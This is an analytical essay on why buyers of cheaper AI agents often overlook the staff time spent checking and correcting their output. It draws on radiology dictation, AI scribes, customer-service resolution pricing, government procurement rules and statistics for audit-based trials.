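One early business case for speech recognition in radiology counted the savings on transcription fees but not the radiologists' extra time. The system cost $789,599 to set up, while the transcription service cost $475,059 a year, according to AuntMinnie's *Voice recognition provides speed cost benefit advantages*. The researchers said the system would pay for itself in 20 months, which is the setup cost divided by the yearly transcription cost. Yet 94% of the reports in their speech recognition sample contained an error, compared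 with 14% of the typed ones.

Houston Methodist's *Improved radiology dictation system* gives a similar calculation from 2016. After the hospital group installed a new system, radiologists edited the reports themselves for 95.8% of examinations, up from 40%. Monthly transcription fees fell from $74,000 to $5,447, and the projected annual saving of $823,000 is simply that drop multiplied by twelve.

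The group had been paying $1.85 per typed report, the cost of 38 seconds of a radiologist's time at $175 an hour. If each of the roughly 37,000 reports a month that no longer went to a typist took a radiologist two extra minutes, as in Rhode Island, that time would have cost about $216,000 a month, three times what the group saved in fees. Two minutes may be too high for newer software with templates, but anything over 38 extra seconds per report would cost more than the fee saved.

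Patients did benefit, as the average wait for a report fell by more than half. But the radiologist Weiss reasonably argued in *Speech recognition* that such a system may partly "shift costs rather than save them".

### Automation that is only just worth buying

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call a technology "so-so" if it is good enough for firms to adopt but makes them only slightly more productive. In their account, automation takes tasks away from workers, but it can also make production cheaper, which raises demand for labour in other tasks. Brilliant technologies have large effects of both kinds, while so-so ones displace workers and produce little gain to make up for it.

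Self-checkout is a familiar example. Suppose a cashier costs a shop 50 cents per customer and a self-checkout till costs 45, so the shop saves 5 cents per customer by installing the tills. If each customer spends an extra minute scanning and bagging, and values that time at only $10 an hour, the customer loses about 17 cents. The tills make sense for the shop, but they leave the shop and the customer together about 12 cents worse off.

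Retailers may bear some of the cost themselves through lost stock. Adrian Beck, who studies retail losses at the University of Leicester, estimated in 2022 that self-checkouts accounted for as much as 23% of retailers' unexplained losses. That figure includes both theft and honest mistakes. It also doesn't show that self-checkouts lose more than staffed tills, because it doesn't account for the share of sales that went through them.

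Acemoglu and Restrepo compare machines with workers, not cheap machines with expensive ones. But like the shop installing its tills, a company can switch to a cheaper agent because the price is slightly lower and someone whose time isn't in the budget does the remaining work. Unlike the shop, the company usually pays that person's wages.

### Errors that practice didn't remove

In *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015) tested whether radiologists at Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town made fewer mistakes as they got used to speech recognition software. Six weeks after the system came into full use in 2010, 25.6% of signed speech recognition reports contained errors, compared with 9.3% of typed ones. Errors that could confuse a clinician or affect treatment appeared in 9.6% of speech recognition reports and 2.3% of typed ones.

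Four years later the hospital had a bigger server but the same software, and 24.3% of reports contained errors. The share with clinically significant errors had fallen to 6%, though the drop could be due to chance. Some errors look absurd, such as "see 5/6" for the neck vertebrae C5/6, but others are easy to miss, such as a report that a breathing tube "appears no" instead of "appears low".

The Mayo Clinic had a lower error rate, though the two hospitals' rates aren't directly comparable because Mayo's proofreaders ignored punctuation. In *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai report that trained transcriptionists proofread 213,977 signed reports between 2011 and 2014. The transcriptionists found errors in 9.7% of the reports, and in 1.9% they couldn't readily tell what the radiologist had meant. The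 error rate fell during the project, and Ringler and colleagues suggest that regular feedback may be the reason.

Radiologists may not realize how often they make errors. In an earlier survey that du Toit and colleagues cite, most radiologists in one department estimated their own error rate at below 10%, while the department's actual rate was 22%.

All these figures count escaped errors, not time. A department can lower its error rate by having radiologists read more carefully, but that uses up more of the time that speech recognition was supposed to save. Du Toit and colleagues raise this objection to their own advice to edit more thoroughly.

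### AI drafts help most with the easy cases

Newer systems draft the report as well as typing it. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, timed eight radiologists in Singapore on 1,054 chest X-rays. Each radiologist first reported the X-rays unaided, then reported the same ones at least four weeks later with an AI that sorted them by urgency and suggested findings. The radiologists could accept or reject each finding before editing the text.

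| AI's urgency rating | Films | Median time unaided | Median time with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 415 | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | 90% |
| Not urgent | 169 | 2 minutes | 33 seconds | 73% |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 minutes | 55 seconds | 54% |
| Critical | 28 | 3 minutes | 1 minute 56 seconds | 36% |

These large savings already account for the time spent on correction. Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggestions on 47% of the films and still finished much sooner. However, they always saw the films unaided first, and two different computer systems recorded the times. Sridharan and colleagues didn't test whether the faster reports were as accurate. A radiologist who spends 12 seconds on a film may have confirmed that it is normal or may have trusted the AI.

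The uneven savings fit an argument Bainbridge made about power stations, chemical plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that a designer who automates a job leaves the operator to watch the machine and do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, so the remaining work is harder on average than the original job.

In Singapore, assuming every film took the median time for its group, normal films made up about 39% of the radiologists' reporting time without the AI and 13% with it. Most of the remaining time went on urgent films. A company that measures an agent on a typical mix of tasks may see a large saving, but it can't assume the same percentage saving on the difficult tasks its senior staff handle.

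The benefit also depends on the person. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports with and without AI drafts. One was 27% faster with the drafts. Another took about 9% longer. That slowdown and the overall time saving of 8% could both be due to chance.

### Note-taking for doctors

An *AI scribe* is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, as radiologists do with their reports. Most doctors in these studies had previously typed their own notes, so the studies mainly compare using AI with not using it.

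Few studies measure the editing separately. The review *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so doctors can't safely skip that step.

Total time on notes is easier to measure, because the hospital's record system logs it. It includes editing, which makes it the better figure for a buyer. The results vary a lot:

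- **Doctors across one health system.** *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a comparison of 3,442 physicians. Note-writing time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per patient among scribe users, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. The extra saving with the scribe was about 12 seconds per patient.
- **Emergency departments.** *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of about 73 seconds per patient, or 24 minutes in a shift with 20 patients. Nobody assigned the scribe at random, so doctors may have used it where it worked best.
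- **Several hospitals together.** A multisite study cited in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* found that doctors spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a little under 3% of those hours.

The simulation may help explain why the first saving was so small. Doctors save little time if editing a draft takes four or five minutes and writing the note themselves would take five. But the two groups were different, and some doctors may save a lot even if the average saving is small.

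AI scribes can be worth buying even if they save little time. The same review describes a randomised trial in which two products, DAX and Nabla, improved doctors' well-being by similar amounts. DAX also made doctors' work feel less demanding.

Doctors fix factual errors in AI-drafted notes as well as spelling mistakes. In interviews reported in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, doctors described misspelled chemotherapy drugs and notes that confused one speaker with another. In one example, a draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. A doctor who knows the patient would probably catch that, but a colleague who reads the note a year later might not.

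### Paying someone else to make the corrections

At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, speech recognition software drafted radiology reports, and transcriptionists proofread them before the radiologists saw them. Crane, Branstetter and colleagues found in *Introducing Speech Recognition Technology without Disrupting Radiologist Efficiency* that transcriptionists proofread reports three times as fast as they typed them. The radiologists also worked more efficiently because they received cleaner drafts.

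Five minutes of proofreading costs $1.33 at the Rhode Island wages, less than the hospital pays for half a minute of a radiologist's time. So the hospital could keep most of what it saved on typing without having its most expensive staff make the corrections.

Correcting drafts saves time only if the drafts are good enough. In a 2003 randomised trial that Johnson and colleagues describe, typists who edited software drafts of psychiatry notes did only 56% to 63% as much work as when they typed from the recording. For endocrinology notes, the figure was 87%. The software was old. Like the workers who corrected poor transcripts of TED talks, these typists would have been faster starting from scratch.

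In other products, the seller pays for the human help. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, paid remote assistants to help its cars. In November 2023, it said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. On average, that much help would occupy only one assistant for every 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise needed more because a car stuck at a junction can't wait for an assistant to become free.

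Presto Automation, which sold automated order-taking to drive-through restaurants, disclosed in 2023 that off-site workers helped with more than 70% of orders. A restaurant manager who measured how often the restaurant's own staff had to step in would have greatly overestimated the software's reliability, but would have been right about the restaurant's labour costs as long as Presto kept paying the off-site workers.

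In these cases, every intervention adds to the seller's costs, so the seller has a reason to reduce the number of interventions. A company that sells an agent by the token has less reason to do so, since it also charges for failed attempts. A seller that includes human correction at a low price may also raise the price later if it has been losing money on the people who make the corrections.

### Which corrections went away?

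Newer speech recognition gets far fewer words wrong. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* compared several systems on dental dictation. Dragon Medical One, a widely used product, typically got about 24% of words wrong, compared with 6% for a specialist system called DigitalTCO. A system that used GPT-4o to transcribe the dictation and correct the result did best. A clinic still using Dragon Medical One could remove most of these errors by changing software, whereas Tygerberg's radiologists couldn't achieve a similar reduction through four years of practice.

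Software can also find some of the errors that remain. In a test on 200 reports with planted errors, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, GPT-4 caught 83% of the errors at 3 cents a report. Senior radiologists caught 89%, but even the fastest human reader cost 42 cents a report. After a hospital in Wuhan added an automatic checker, the share of finished reports with errors such as a wrong word or a left-right mix-up fell from 4.19% to 0.85% (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025, *RadCLARE*). The true rates may be higher, because experts who read 1,000 of the earlier reports found 506 errors.

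Checkers also create some work. When few reports contain errors, many of the alarms are false, and a person has to review each one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, reduced this work by having language models check the reports in three passes. Reports needing human review fell from 192 to 88 per thousand. The total cost, including the reviewers' pay, fell from $9.72 to $5.58 per thousand reports, and the system caught errors as well as before.

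Omissions have been harder to reduce. A person or program can find a wrong word on the page, but a doctor can notice a missing symptom only by remembering that the patient mentioned it. A program that checks only the finished text can't help much. The doctor also still has to read every draft before signing it, however few errors it contains, and reading will take up a growing share of the work as the other corrections disappear.

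Handing correction work to users may also be hard to reverse. When Tygerberg introduced speech recognition, its radiologists could still send a dictation to one of the department's two transcriptionists. By 2014, the department no longer routinely used typed dictation, even though a quarter of signed reports still contained errors.

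## Do the figures buyers use show the supervision work?

The hospitals that bought speech recognition counted the typing fees they saved and left out their radiologists' time. Companies that buy AI agents have more figures to choose from, but hardly any include the hours staff spend on supervision. Several can improve when an agent gets worse, because an error that nobody notices counts as a success.

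### Prices and benchmark scores

Sellers usually quote a price per token or per seat (a flat subscription for one user). Neither price includes the operator's time. A token bill at least rises when an agent has to try again, but a seat subscription stays the same. The company pays as much for an employee who runs a weak agent five times to get one usable spreadsheet as for a colleague whose agent succeeds the first time. Costa points out that companies with flat ChatGPT Enterprise seats can't see in dollars how much their staff use them.

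A benchmark score divided by price takes some account of quality, but a big drop in price easily outweighs a big drop in reliability. In Styles and Miller's test of office tasks, Qwen3.5 completed more than 80 times as many tasks per dollar as Claude Fable 5 but did something harmful about 11 times as often. Cost-of-pass is the inverse of this ratio, so it also leaves out the cost of repairing the damage.

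Costa recommends cost-of-pass and the price per attempt alongside three other measures, none of which includes staff time. The *burn multiplier* is the number of tokens an agent uses divided by the number a single answer would take. It is around seven for coding agents. An agent that tests its own program before handing it over looks wasteful on this measure, even if the testing saves a developer half an hour.

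Another of Costa's measures compares the cost of a success on hard tasks with the cost on easy ones. Costa's last measure is the extra cost-of-pass for each extra point of accuracy. In the GAIA comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the more accurate model costs about 30 cents more per success for each extra point. Whether a point is worth 30 cents depends on how much time people lose to a failure, which the buyer would have to find out separately.

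### Accepted output and hours saved

A company can also count how much of an agent's output its staff accept without changes. This works if staff check well. In the supplier report example, a manager who catches four out of every five failures accepts 96 of 100 reports from the expensive agent and 88 of 100 from the cheap one, so the right agent scores higher.

But suppose the cheap agent's errors are harder to spot, and the manager catches only one in five. The table shows how the two agents would then compare.

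| Measure | Expensive agent | Cheap agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI price per report | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Good reports per $100 of AI spending | 19 | 170 |
| Reports accepted without changes | 96% | 97% |
| Manager's time per report | 42.4 minutes | 41.8 minutes |
| Full cost per report | $50.40 | $78.30 |

The cheap agent does better on every measure except the last. It gets ten more reports in a hundred wrong, but the manager accepts most of the bad ones, and another department spends five hours cleaning up after each. These numbers are invented, but people do accept wrong answers often enough for this to matter. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and an acceptance rate would have counted those as successes.

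Asking staff how many hours AI saves them wouldn't reveal the problem. The manager in the table could honestly report saving slightly more time with the cheap agent, because someone else does the cleanup. People also misjudge their own time, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

### Customers kept from staff

Customer service departments often measure the share of conversations that an AI agent handles without passing them to staff. The figure includes every conversation that ended without reaching a person, whatever the reason. It can rise because the agent answers questions it should have passed on or because the company makes its staff hard to reach.

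Suppose 1,000 customers write to a company. A cautious agent answers 600 of them correctly and passes 400 to staff. A bolder agent answers 550 correctly, gives wrong answers to 150 and passes 300 to staff. The bolder agent responds to 70% of customers without passing them to staff, compared with 60% for the cautious one.

If 120 of the 150 misled customers phone the company later, staff deal with 420 people instead of 400. The other 30 give up, and the company may never learn why. A manager who checked the phone lines as well as the chat window would notice the extra calls, but many of those calls may go to a different team.

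### Paying for each resolved case

Some sellers charge only when their agent resolves a case. This is better for the buyer than charging by the token, because the seller pays for the computing that failed attempts use. How well it protects the buyer depends on what counts as resolved.

Intercom charges 99 cents for each case that Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves by chat or email. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's guide to these charges, lists two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "That helped." In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A help page on Fin's website sets the waiting period for an assumed resolution at 24 hours.

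If a frustrated customer gives up, the conversation therefore counts as resolved and the buyer pays 99 cents. Sher acknowledges this and advises buyers to set rules that pass frustrated customers to staff, which costs nothing extra. But if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, Intercom treats the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it.

Staff can do part of the work in a case that still counts as resolved. If an employee sees that Fin has given a wrong answer and steps in before the customer asks for help, the buyer pays for the resolution as well as the employee's time. The buyer also pays for a resolution if a customer asks for a person, Fin asks for some details first, and the customer stops replying.

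Intercom also charges 99 cents when Fin follows a procedure the buyer designed to end with a handoff to staff. That may be fair if Fin has already gathered what the employee needs, but the 99 cents isn't the full cost of the case.

The refund rule gives buyers some protection. If a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom removes the charge. It also charges nothing when Fin can't answer or, in most cases, when the customer asks for a person. But the refund covers only the same conversation, so if the customer phones instead, the original conversation would presumably still count as resolved.

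If the misled customers all phoned or gave up, the cautious agent in the earlier example would cost $594 at Fin's price and the bolder one $693. Both would cost 99 cents per resolved case. Adding staff time, at ten minutes per contact and $30 an hour, brings the total to $2,594 for the cautious agent and $2,793 for the bolder one. The buyer would therefore pay $199 more for the less reliable agent, with $99 going to the seller and $100 to staff time.

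Some buyers have noticed the problem. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) wrote that Fin had taken part in 40 of their company's tickets over four weeks and marked 16 as resolved. Intercom had already dealt with the billing complaint by removing the charge when customers replied again, but bosbeest still objected to how Fin decided a case was resolved. With 40 tickets, each wrongly assumed resolution raises the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. A company with so few tickets can read every conversation, but one with 40,000 probably has to rely on the reported total.

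Other sellers define success differently, so a 60% resolution rate from one may not mean the same as 60% from another. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handoff to staff, and a finding by an AI judge that the conversation was resolved. A customer's silence alone doesn't count as a resolution, which should exclude many who gave up. But a judge that reads only the conversation could still accept a confident wrong answer.

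### Split budgets and token caps

Even accurate figures may not reach anyone who can act on them, because one department pays for the agent and others pay for its failures. Suppose the food company's IT department switches to the cheap agent, and the manager catches four in five failures with either agent. Over a hundred reports, IT saves $450, and the head of IT meets a savings target. But the purchasing department spends eight more hours on corrections, at a cost of $480, and the finance department spends ten more hours on cleanup, at a cost of $600, so the company loses $630 overall.

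Costa recommends charging the AI bill to the department that uses the agent. This would help a little, because purchasing would see that it was saving $450 and losing $480, but it still wouldn't see the finance department's $600.

A token cap has a similar effect. According to Costa, Uber's chief technology officer said in May 2026 that the company had used up its full-year AI budget by April, after giving coding agents to about 5,000 engineers. The heaviest users were each spending $500 to $2,000 a month. Uber then capped spending at $1,500 per employee.

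An engineer who has to cut monthly spending from $2,000 to $1,500 saves Uber $500 a month. At $60 an hour, that pays for a little over eight hours, or about two hours a week. If the engineer stays under the cap by using a weaker model and spends three more hours a week fixing its code, Uber loses money, but its spending report still shows a $500 saving. The engineer might instead give the agent fewer tasks, which could reduce supervision.

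Uber hasn't published data on hours that would show which of these happened. It did have reason to question the spending. Landymore reports that a senior executive saw no clear productivity gains to match the cost.

Companies have trouble controlling even the AI bill. In a survey of 500 finance leaders that Costa cites, 79% of organisations had overspent their AI budgets in the past year. The share was 89% among those that rated their cost management as mature and 69% among beginners, which Costa attributes to experienced organisations using more AI. An overspent budget also has an owner who must explain it, whereas extra hours of checking are spread over several departments and probably don't get the same attention.

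### What purchasing rules ask for

Governments buy AI under written rules, which could require officials to count staff time. The main US document is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It appears to still be in force, since the OECD added an entry for it, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), to its database of AI policies in July.

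Under the memo, agencies must test vendors' systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must also let agencies monitor performance regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data that resemble real use and the vendor can't see. A buyer who does this well should learn how often each agent fails, which is half of the information needed for the break-even calculation.

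The memo doesn't require agencies to estimate how much staff time a failure takes. It says they should periodically evaluate a system's value, taking into account its effectiveness, efficiency, risk, and operating and maintenance costs. An official could count supervision hours under efficiency or operating costs, but doesn't have to. Vought expects some of this work to grow, since staff should prepare for "a more active role in performance monitoring", but the memo doesn't ask agencies to estimate or record how long that work takes.

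The memo also excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency can therefore follow the memo fully without evaluating the AI that many of its staff use every day.

A companion memo, M-25-21, covers the use of AI after purchase. According to the National Law Review, it requires agencies to provide adequate human oversight, including training and ways for people to intervene, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The requirement does not specify a number of hours for this supervision.

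Later federal rules have dealt with other matters. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set contract terms for buying language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, has also drafted a standard AI clause. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised version in August. One complaint was that the clause might exclude open-source AI, which would rule out many of the cheaper models.

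The EU's AI Act requires *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to assign oversight of any system it classes as high-risk to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that compares cardboard suppliers would not.

The Act originally set this duty to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, for many systems until December 2027. A buyer therefore has to check which date applies. The duty concerns who oversees the system, and a deployer can meet it without estimating how many hours the oversight will take.

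The EU's model contract clauses, which public buyers can choose to use, turn the AI Act's requirements into obligations for the supplier. One obligation is that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. A supplier could meet it whether the agent needs five minutes of oversight a day or three hours.

British guidance comes closer to counting supervision time. The government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. The Treasury's Green Book, a general guide to appraising public spending, tells departments to include the cost of employees' time when they compare options. A department that applied this to two AI agents would need to estimate the supervision hours for each. It could still easily leave out time spent by the people who receive the output, and an estimate made before the purchase may be wrong.

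### AI tools for 47 cents

The US government's AI purchases also show that the purchase price can be a small part of the cost of using AI. In August 2025, GSA's OneGov programme began letting federal agencies buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency and Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026, more than 120 orders had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At $60 an hour, 47 cents pays for 28 seconds of one employee's time, so almost all of the cost of using Gemini was wages.

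The deals have since diverged. ChatGPT's new agreement runs through 2028 and charges by consumption (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). In October, Wilkinson reported a 40% discount on Claude tokens with no minimum purchase (2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended the 47-cent offer until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

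Agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude will now pay for repeated attempts, so they will see some of the cost of failure. They will also have the same reason as companies to cap tokens or use cheaper models.

GSA says OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. Robles reported in August 2026 that the AI savings came from limited-time discounts (*OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). If GSA measures the savings against normal prices, they are real only to the extent that agencies would have bought the tools at those prices.

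A discount doesn't make a model less reliable, so these deals didn't increase the supervision needed for each task. But almost free tools probably led people to use AI for more tasks. At $60 an hour, the claimed saving of $400 a year covers about eight minutes of checking a week. Staff who spend longer than that checking the extra output use up the saving, unless the output is worth their time.

Dependence on the tools may be another hidden cost, as FedScoop points out. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, said at a webinar that most people stay with the tool they have because switching is so much trouble. She has also written that the real costs, including "lifecycle costs, operational dependency, and reduced negotiating leverage", come after the cheap offer. Unlike these costs, the supervision work starts on the first day.

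### Total cost of ownership

*Total cost of ownership* is the cost of buying, running and maintaining something over its whole life. It is a much better basis than purchase price for choosing an agent, but only if the buyer includes the cost of people's time.

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), Laurent Goujon, the chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, gives the example of a company whose 500 computer components produce 36,500 alerts and incidents a year. AI agents handle some of them, and running the agents costs about €450,000 a year. Of this, 60%, or €270,000, pays for human governance by two full-time employees who set the agents' rules and audit them. Another 7%, or about €30,000, pays for inference, and the rest pays for software to control and monitor the agents.

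Goujon assumed all the inputs, so the 60% is not evidence of what any company spends, but his example shows what a total can leave out. He puts the cost of reviewing the agents' actions at about €338,000, more than the cost of governance, and the cost of their errors at €101,000. But he subtracts both from the savings instead of adding them to the total cost of ownership. Adding them raises the total to €889,000, of which governance and review make up 68% and inference only 3%.

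In this example, even a free model could be a bad buy. It would save €30,000 a year, but each extra percentage point of errors costs about €34,000, so a rise in the error rate from 3% to 3.9% would cancel the saving.

Goujon's overall measure, the net savings divided by the total cost of ownership, accounts for errors but can still be misleading. If the free model raised the error rate to 5%, the ratio would rise slightly, from 2.78 to 2.82, even though the company would be about €37,000 a year worse off. The ratio would rise because removing the inference cost shrinks the denominator. A buyer comparing two agents should therefore subtract the costs from the savings instead of dividing by them.

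The result also depends much more on supervision than on the price of computing. Goujon's pessimistic figures for supervision and errors alone lower the ratio from 2.78 to 1.54, while those for inference alone lower it only to 2.42.

A GAO review found that federal agencies buying AI were often unsure even about more visible costs, such as licence fees and long-term infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Army officials described proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for the AI in one combat vehicle. Agencies that are this unsure about their bills may not have much attention left for the staff hours spent on supervision.

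*Cloud-cost accounting*, often called FinOps, is meant to make such bills clearer by tracking who in an organisation uses which computing services and assigning each cost to a team. In a separate report, GAO recommended that GSA require agencies to use it and report the benefits.

Companies are now extending the practice to AI. According to Costa, the Linux Foundation announced a Tokenomics Foundation in 2026 to add tokens to an existing standard format for cloud bills. Google Cloud, Microsoft and JPMorganChase are among its supporters. A common format should make suppliers easier to compare, especially when one charges by the seat and another by the token.

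But it covers only the AI bill, not payroll. Costa's own proposal for managing token spending would collect data from suppliers, cloud bills, usage logs and company cards, because one company found $120,000 a year of AI purchases that appeared only on employees' cards. The proposal would not collect the hours staff spend checking and correcting the output. In Goujon's example, perfect token accounts would cover only 3% of the company's costs.

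### Why buyers leave the hours out

Buyers have some good reasons for not counting supervision. A manager who reads an agent's supplier report is both checking the agent's work and deciding which supplier to use, and would have had to read the report even if a colleague had written it. Somebody would have to decide how many of the 40 minutes to count as supervision. This matters less when comparing two agents, since only the difference in time counts, but that difference may be a few minutes a week, and the manager's workload varies by hours from week to week for other reasons.

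Measuring also takes time. If the manager spends two minutes recording the hours for each report, logging a hundred reports costs $200, almost half of the $450 the cheap agent saves. The finance department would need its own log, and would have to trace a cancelled order, weeks later, to an expired certificate in one report. For an agent that does many small tasks, logging every task could cost more than the supervision itself.

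Closer observation gives better data but intrudes on staff. METR could analyse screen recordings because the developers it recorded had agreed to take part in a study. Employees may reasonably object if a change of AI supplier leads their company to record their screens. They may also hurry their checks if they suspect that managers will judge them on the time taken. The agent would then seem to need less supervision, and more of its errors would reach other people.

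A finance director could also argue that salaries are fixed, so an extra hour of checking costs the company nothing in cash. Goujon applies the same reasoning to savings, since time an agent frees up lowers spending only if the company then pays for less work. In his main scenario, the agents pay for themselves in cash only if the company turns at least 36% of the net savings into lower spending. A company can reasonably count only cash, as long as it does so for both costs and savings. If it treats the hours an agent saves as money and the hours the agent takes up as free, almost any agent will look worth buying.

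## How can a buyer test the cheaper agent and keep the saving?

A company can find out whether a cheaper agent adds supervision work by trying it and the more expensive agent on its own tasks. The company has to time everyone who handles the results, because timing only the operators will favour whichever agent's errors they miss.

### Setting up the trial

For the supplier reports, a program would assign each request to the cheap or the expensive agent at random. If managers chose, they would probably give the hard reports to the expensive agent, which would make the cheap one look more reliable than it is. Each manager should also work with both agents, so that one fast manager doesn't skew the comparison.

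A timer should record how long the manager spends on each report, from writing the instructions to sending the report on. Managers' estimates aren't reliable enough, given how badly the developers in METR's study judged their speed. An auditor who doesn't know which agent wrote a report then checks the final version for errors. Each report also needs a reference number, so the finance department can record any hours it spends on a bad one weeks later.

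Lijo, whose checklist for such studies includes the timing and the blind audit, points out that auditors miss errors too. If they miss the same share of both agents' errors, the gap between the agents looks smaller than it is, but no false gap appears. If they find one agent's errors more easily, the audit can show a gap that doesn't exist. For example, a cheap agent that makes obvious mistakes might look worse than an expensive one that makes subtle ones.

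If managers would know which agent they are using after the purchase, the company should also tell them during the trial. Otherwise they will check both agents' reports the same way, and the trial won't show how much more time they would spend on reports they knew came from the cheaper agent.

The company can then calculate how expensive an escaped error has to be before the cheap agent stops paying:

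break-even cost of an escaped error = (saving on inference − cost of extra operator time) ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Suppose the cheap agent saves $4.50 a report, takes two more minutes of the manager's time and lets through two more errors per hundred reports. At $60 an hour, the manager's extra time costs $2, which leaves a saving of $2.50 a report. The company breaks even if each extra error costs $2.50 ÷ 0.02, or $125. If the finance department's records show that it spends more than about two hours on each bad report, at the same hourly rate, the company should keep the expensive agent.

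### How many tasks the trial needs

People's times vary so much from task to task that a small trial can easily miss a difference that matters. Lijo calculates that a trial the size of METR's first, with 16 developers and 246 tasks, has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in time only if the difference is 25% or more. To have the same chance of detecting a 10% difference, a trial would need about 1,350 tasks and, if developers were added in proportion, nearly 90 people.

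A trial on the supplier reports would need about that much precision, because the manager spends 43 minutes on an average report from the expensive agent, including corrections, and the $4.50 saving is worth about 10% of that time. At a hundred reports a year, the trial would take more than 13 years. For developers who would lose the saving if supervision rose 6%, the same calculation gives about 3,600 tasks. A company with 20,000 developers could finish those in days, but most companies couldn't. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because METR compared AI with no AI, and times with two similar agents may vary less.

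A smaller company can measure failure rates instead. By the standard formula, it needs about 140 reports from each agent to have the same chance of telling a 15% failure rate from a 5% one. It can also assign both agents the same reports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends comparing results task by task, because a task that is hard for one system is often hard for the other, and matching the tasks removes that noise. The company can then time a few dozen corrections and put the average into the break-even formula.

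This shortcut doesn't measure escaped errors, which are rarer and so take longer to count. If errors reach the finance department in one of every hundred reports from the expensive agent and three of every hundred from the cheap one, the buyer needs more than 750 reports from each to show the difference reliably.

### When can staff stop checking?

Staff save the most time when an agent is reliable enough that they can stop checking every output. To justify that, the company needs a run of careful audits without a single failure. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks, the chance that 300 audits in a row find nothing wrong is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. After 300 clean audits, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The general rule is:

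clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ tolerable failure rate

Suppose an agent copies amounts from 20,000 invoices a year into the food company's accounts. Checking an invoice takes two minutes and costs $2, and an uncaught error costs $200 to fix. Checking every invoice saves money only if more than 1% are wrong, so the tolerable failure rate is 1% and the company needs 300 audits that find no errors. These audits take ten hours and cost $600.

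If the agent's real failure rate is 0.2%, it makes about 40 errors a year, which cost $8,000. Checking everything would cost $40,000, so the company saves $32,000 a year by stopping the checks. Switching to a cheap agent that costs four cents less per invoice saves only $800. If the cheap agent can pass the audit, the company should use it. If only the expensive one can, the company would have to spend $40,000 a year on checking to get the cheap agent's $800 saving.

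Even an agent that fails on only 0.5% of invoices, half the tolerable rate, has about a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 and so not passing. After one error, the company needs about 475 audits in total, with no further errors, to reach the same confidence. The audits also have to be thorough. If auditors miss nearly half the errors, as people did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 300 clean audits only show that the failure rate is below about 2%.

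The result applies only to the model and kind of task tested. Jarmak advises giving an agent more authority over one type of action at a time, since a good record of copying invoices doesn't show that it can send emails reliably. Changes of model are a bigger problem. Mike Saeks of Cursor, whom 锦缎 quotes from the Journal's report, said that the best model for a given task used to change every few months and now seems to change several times a week. A company that switches models each time will have to restart its 300 audits before it can finish them.

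### Where the cheap agent should win

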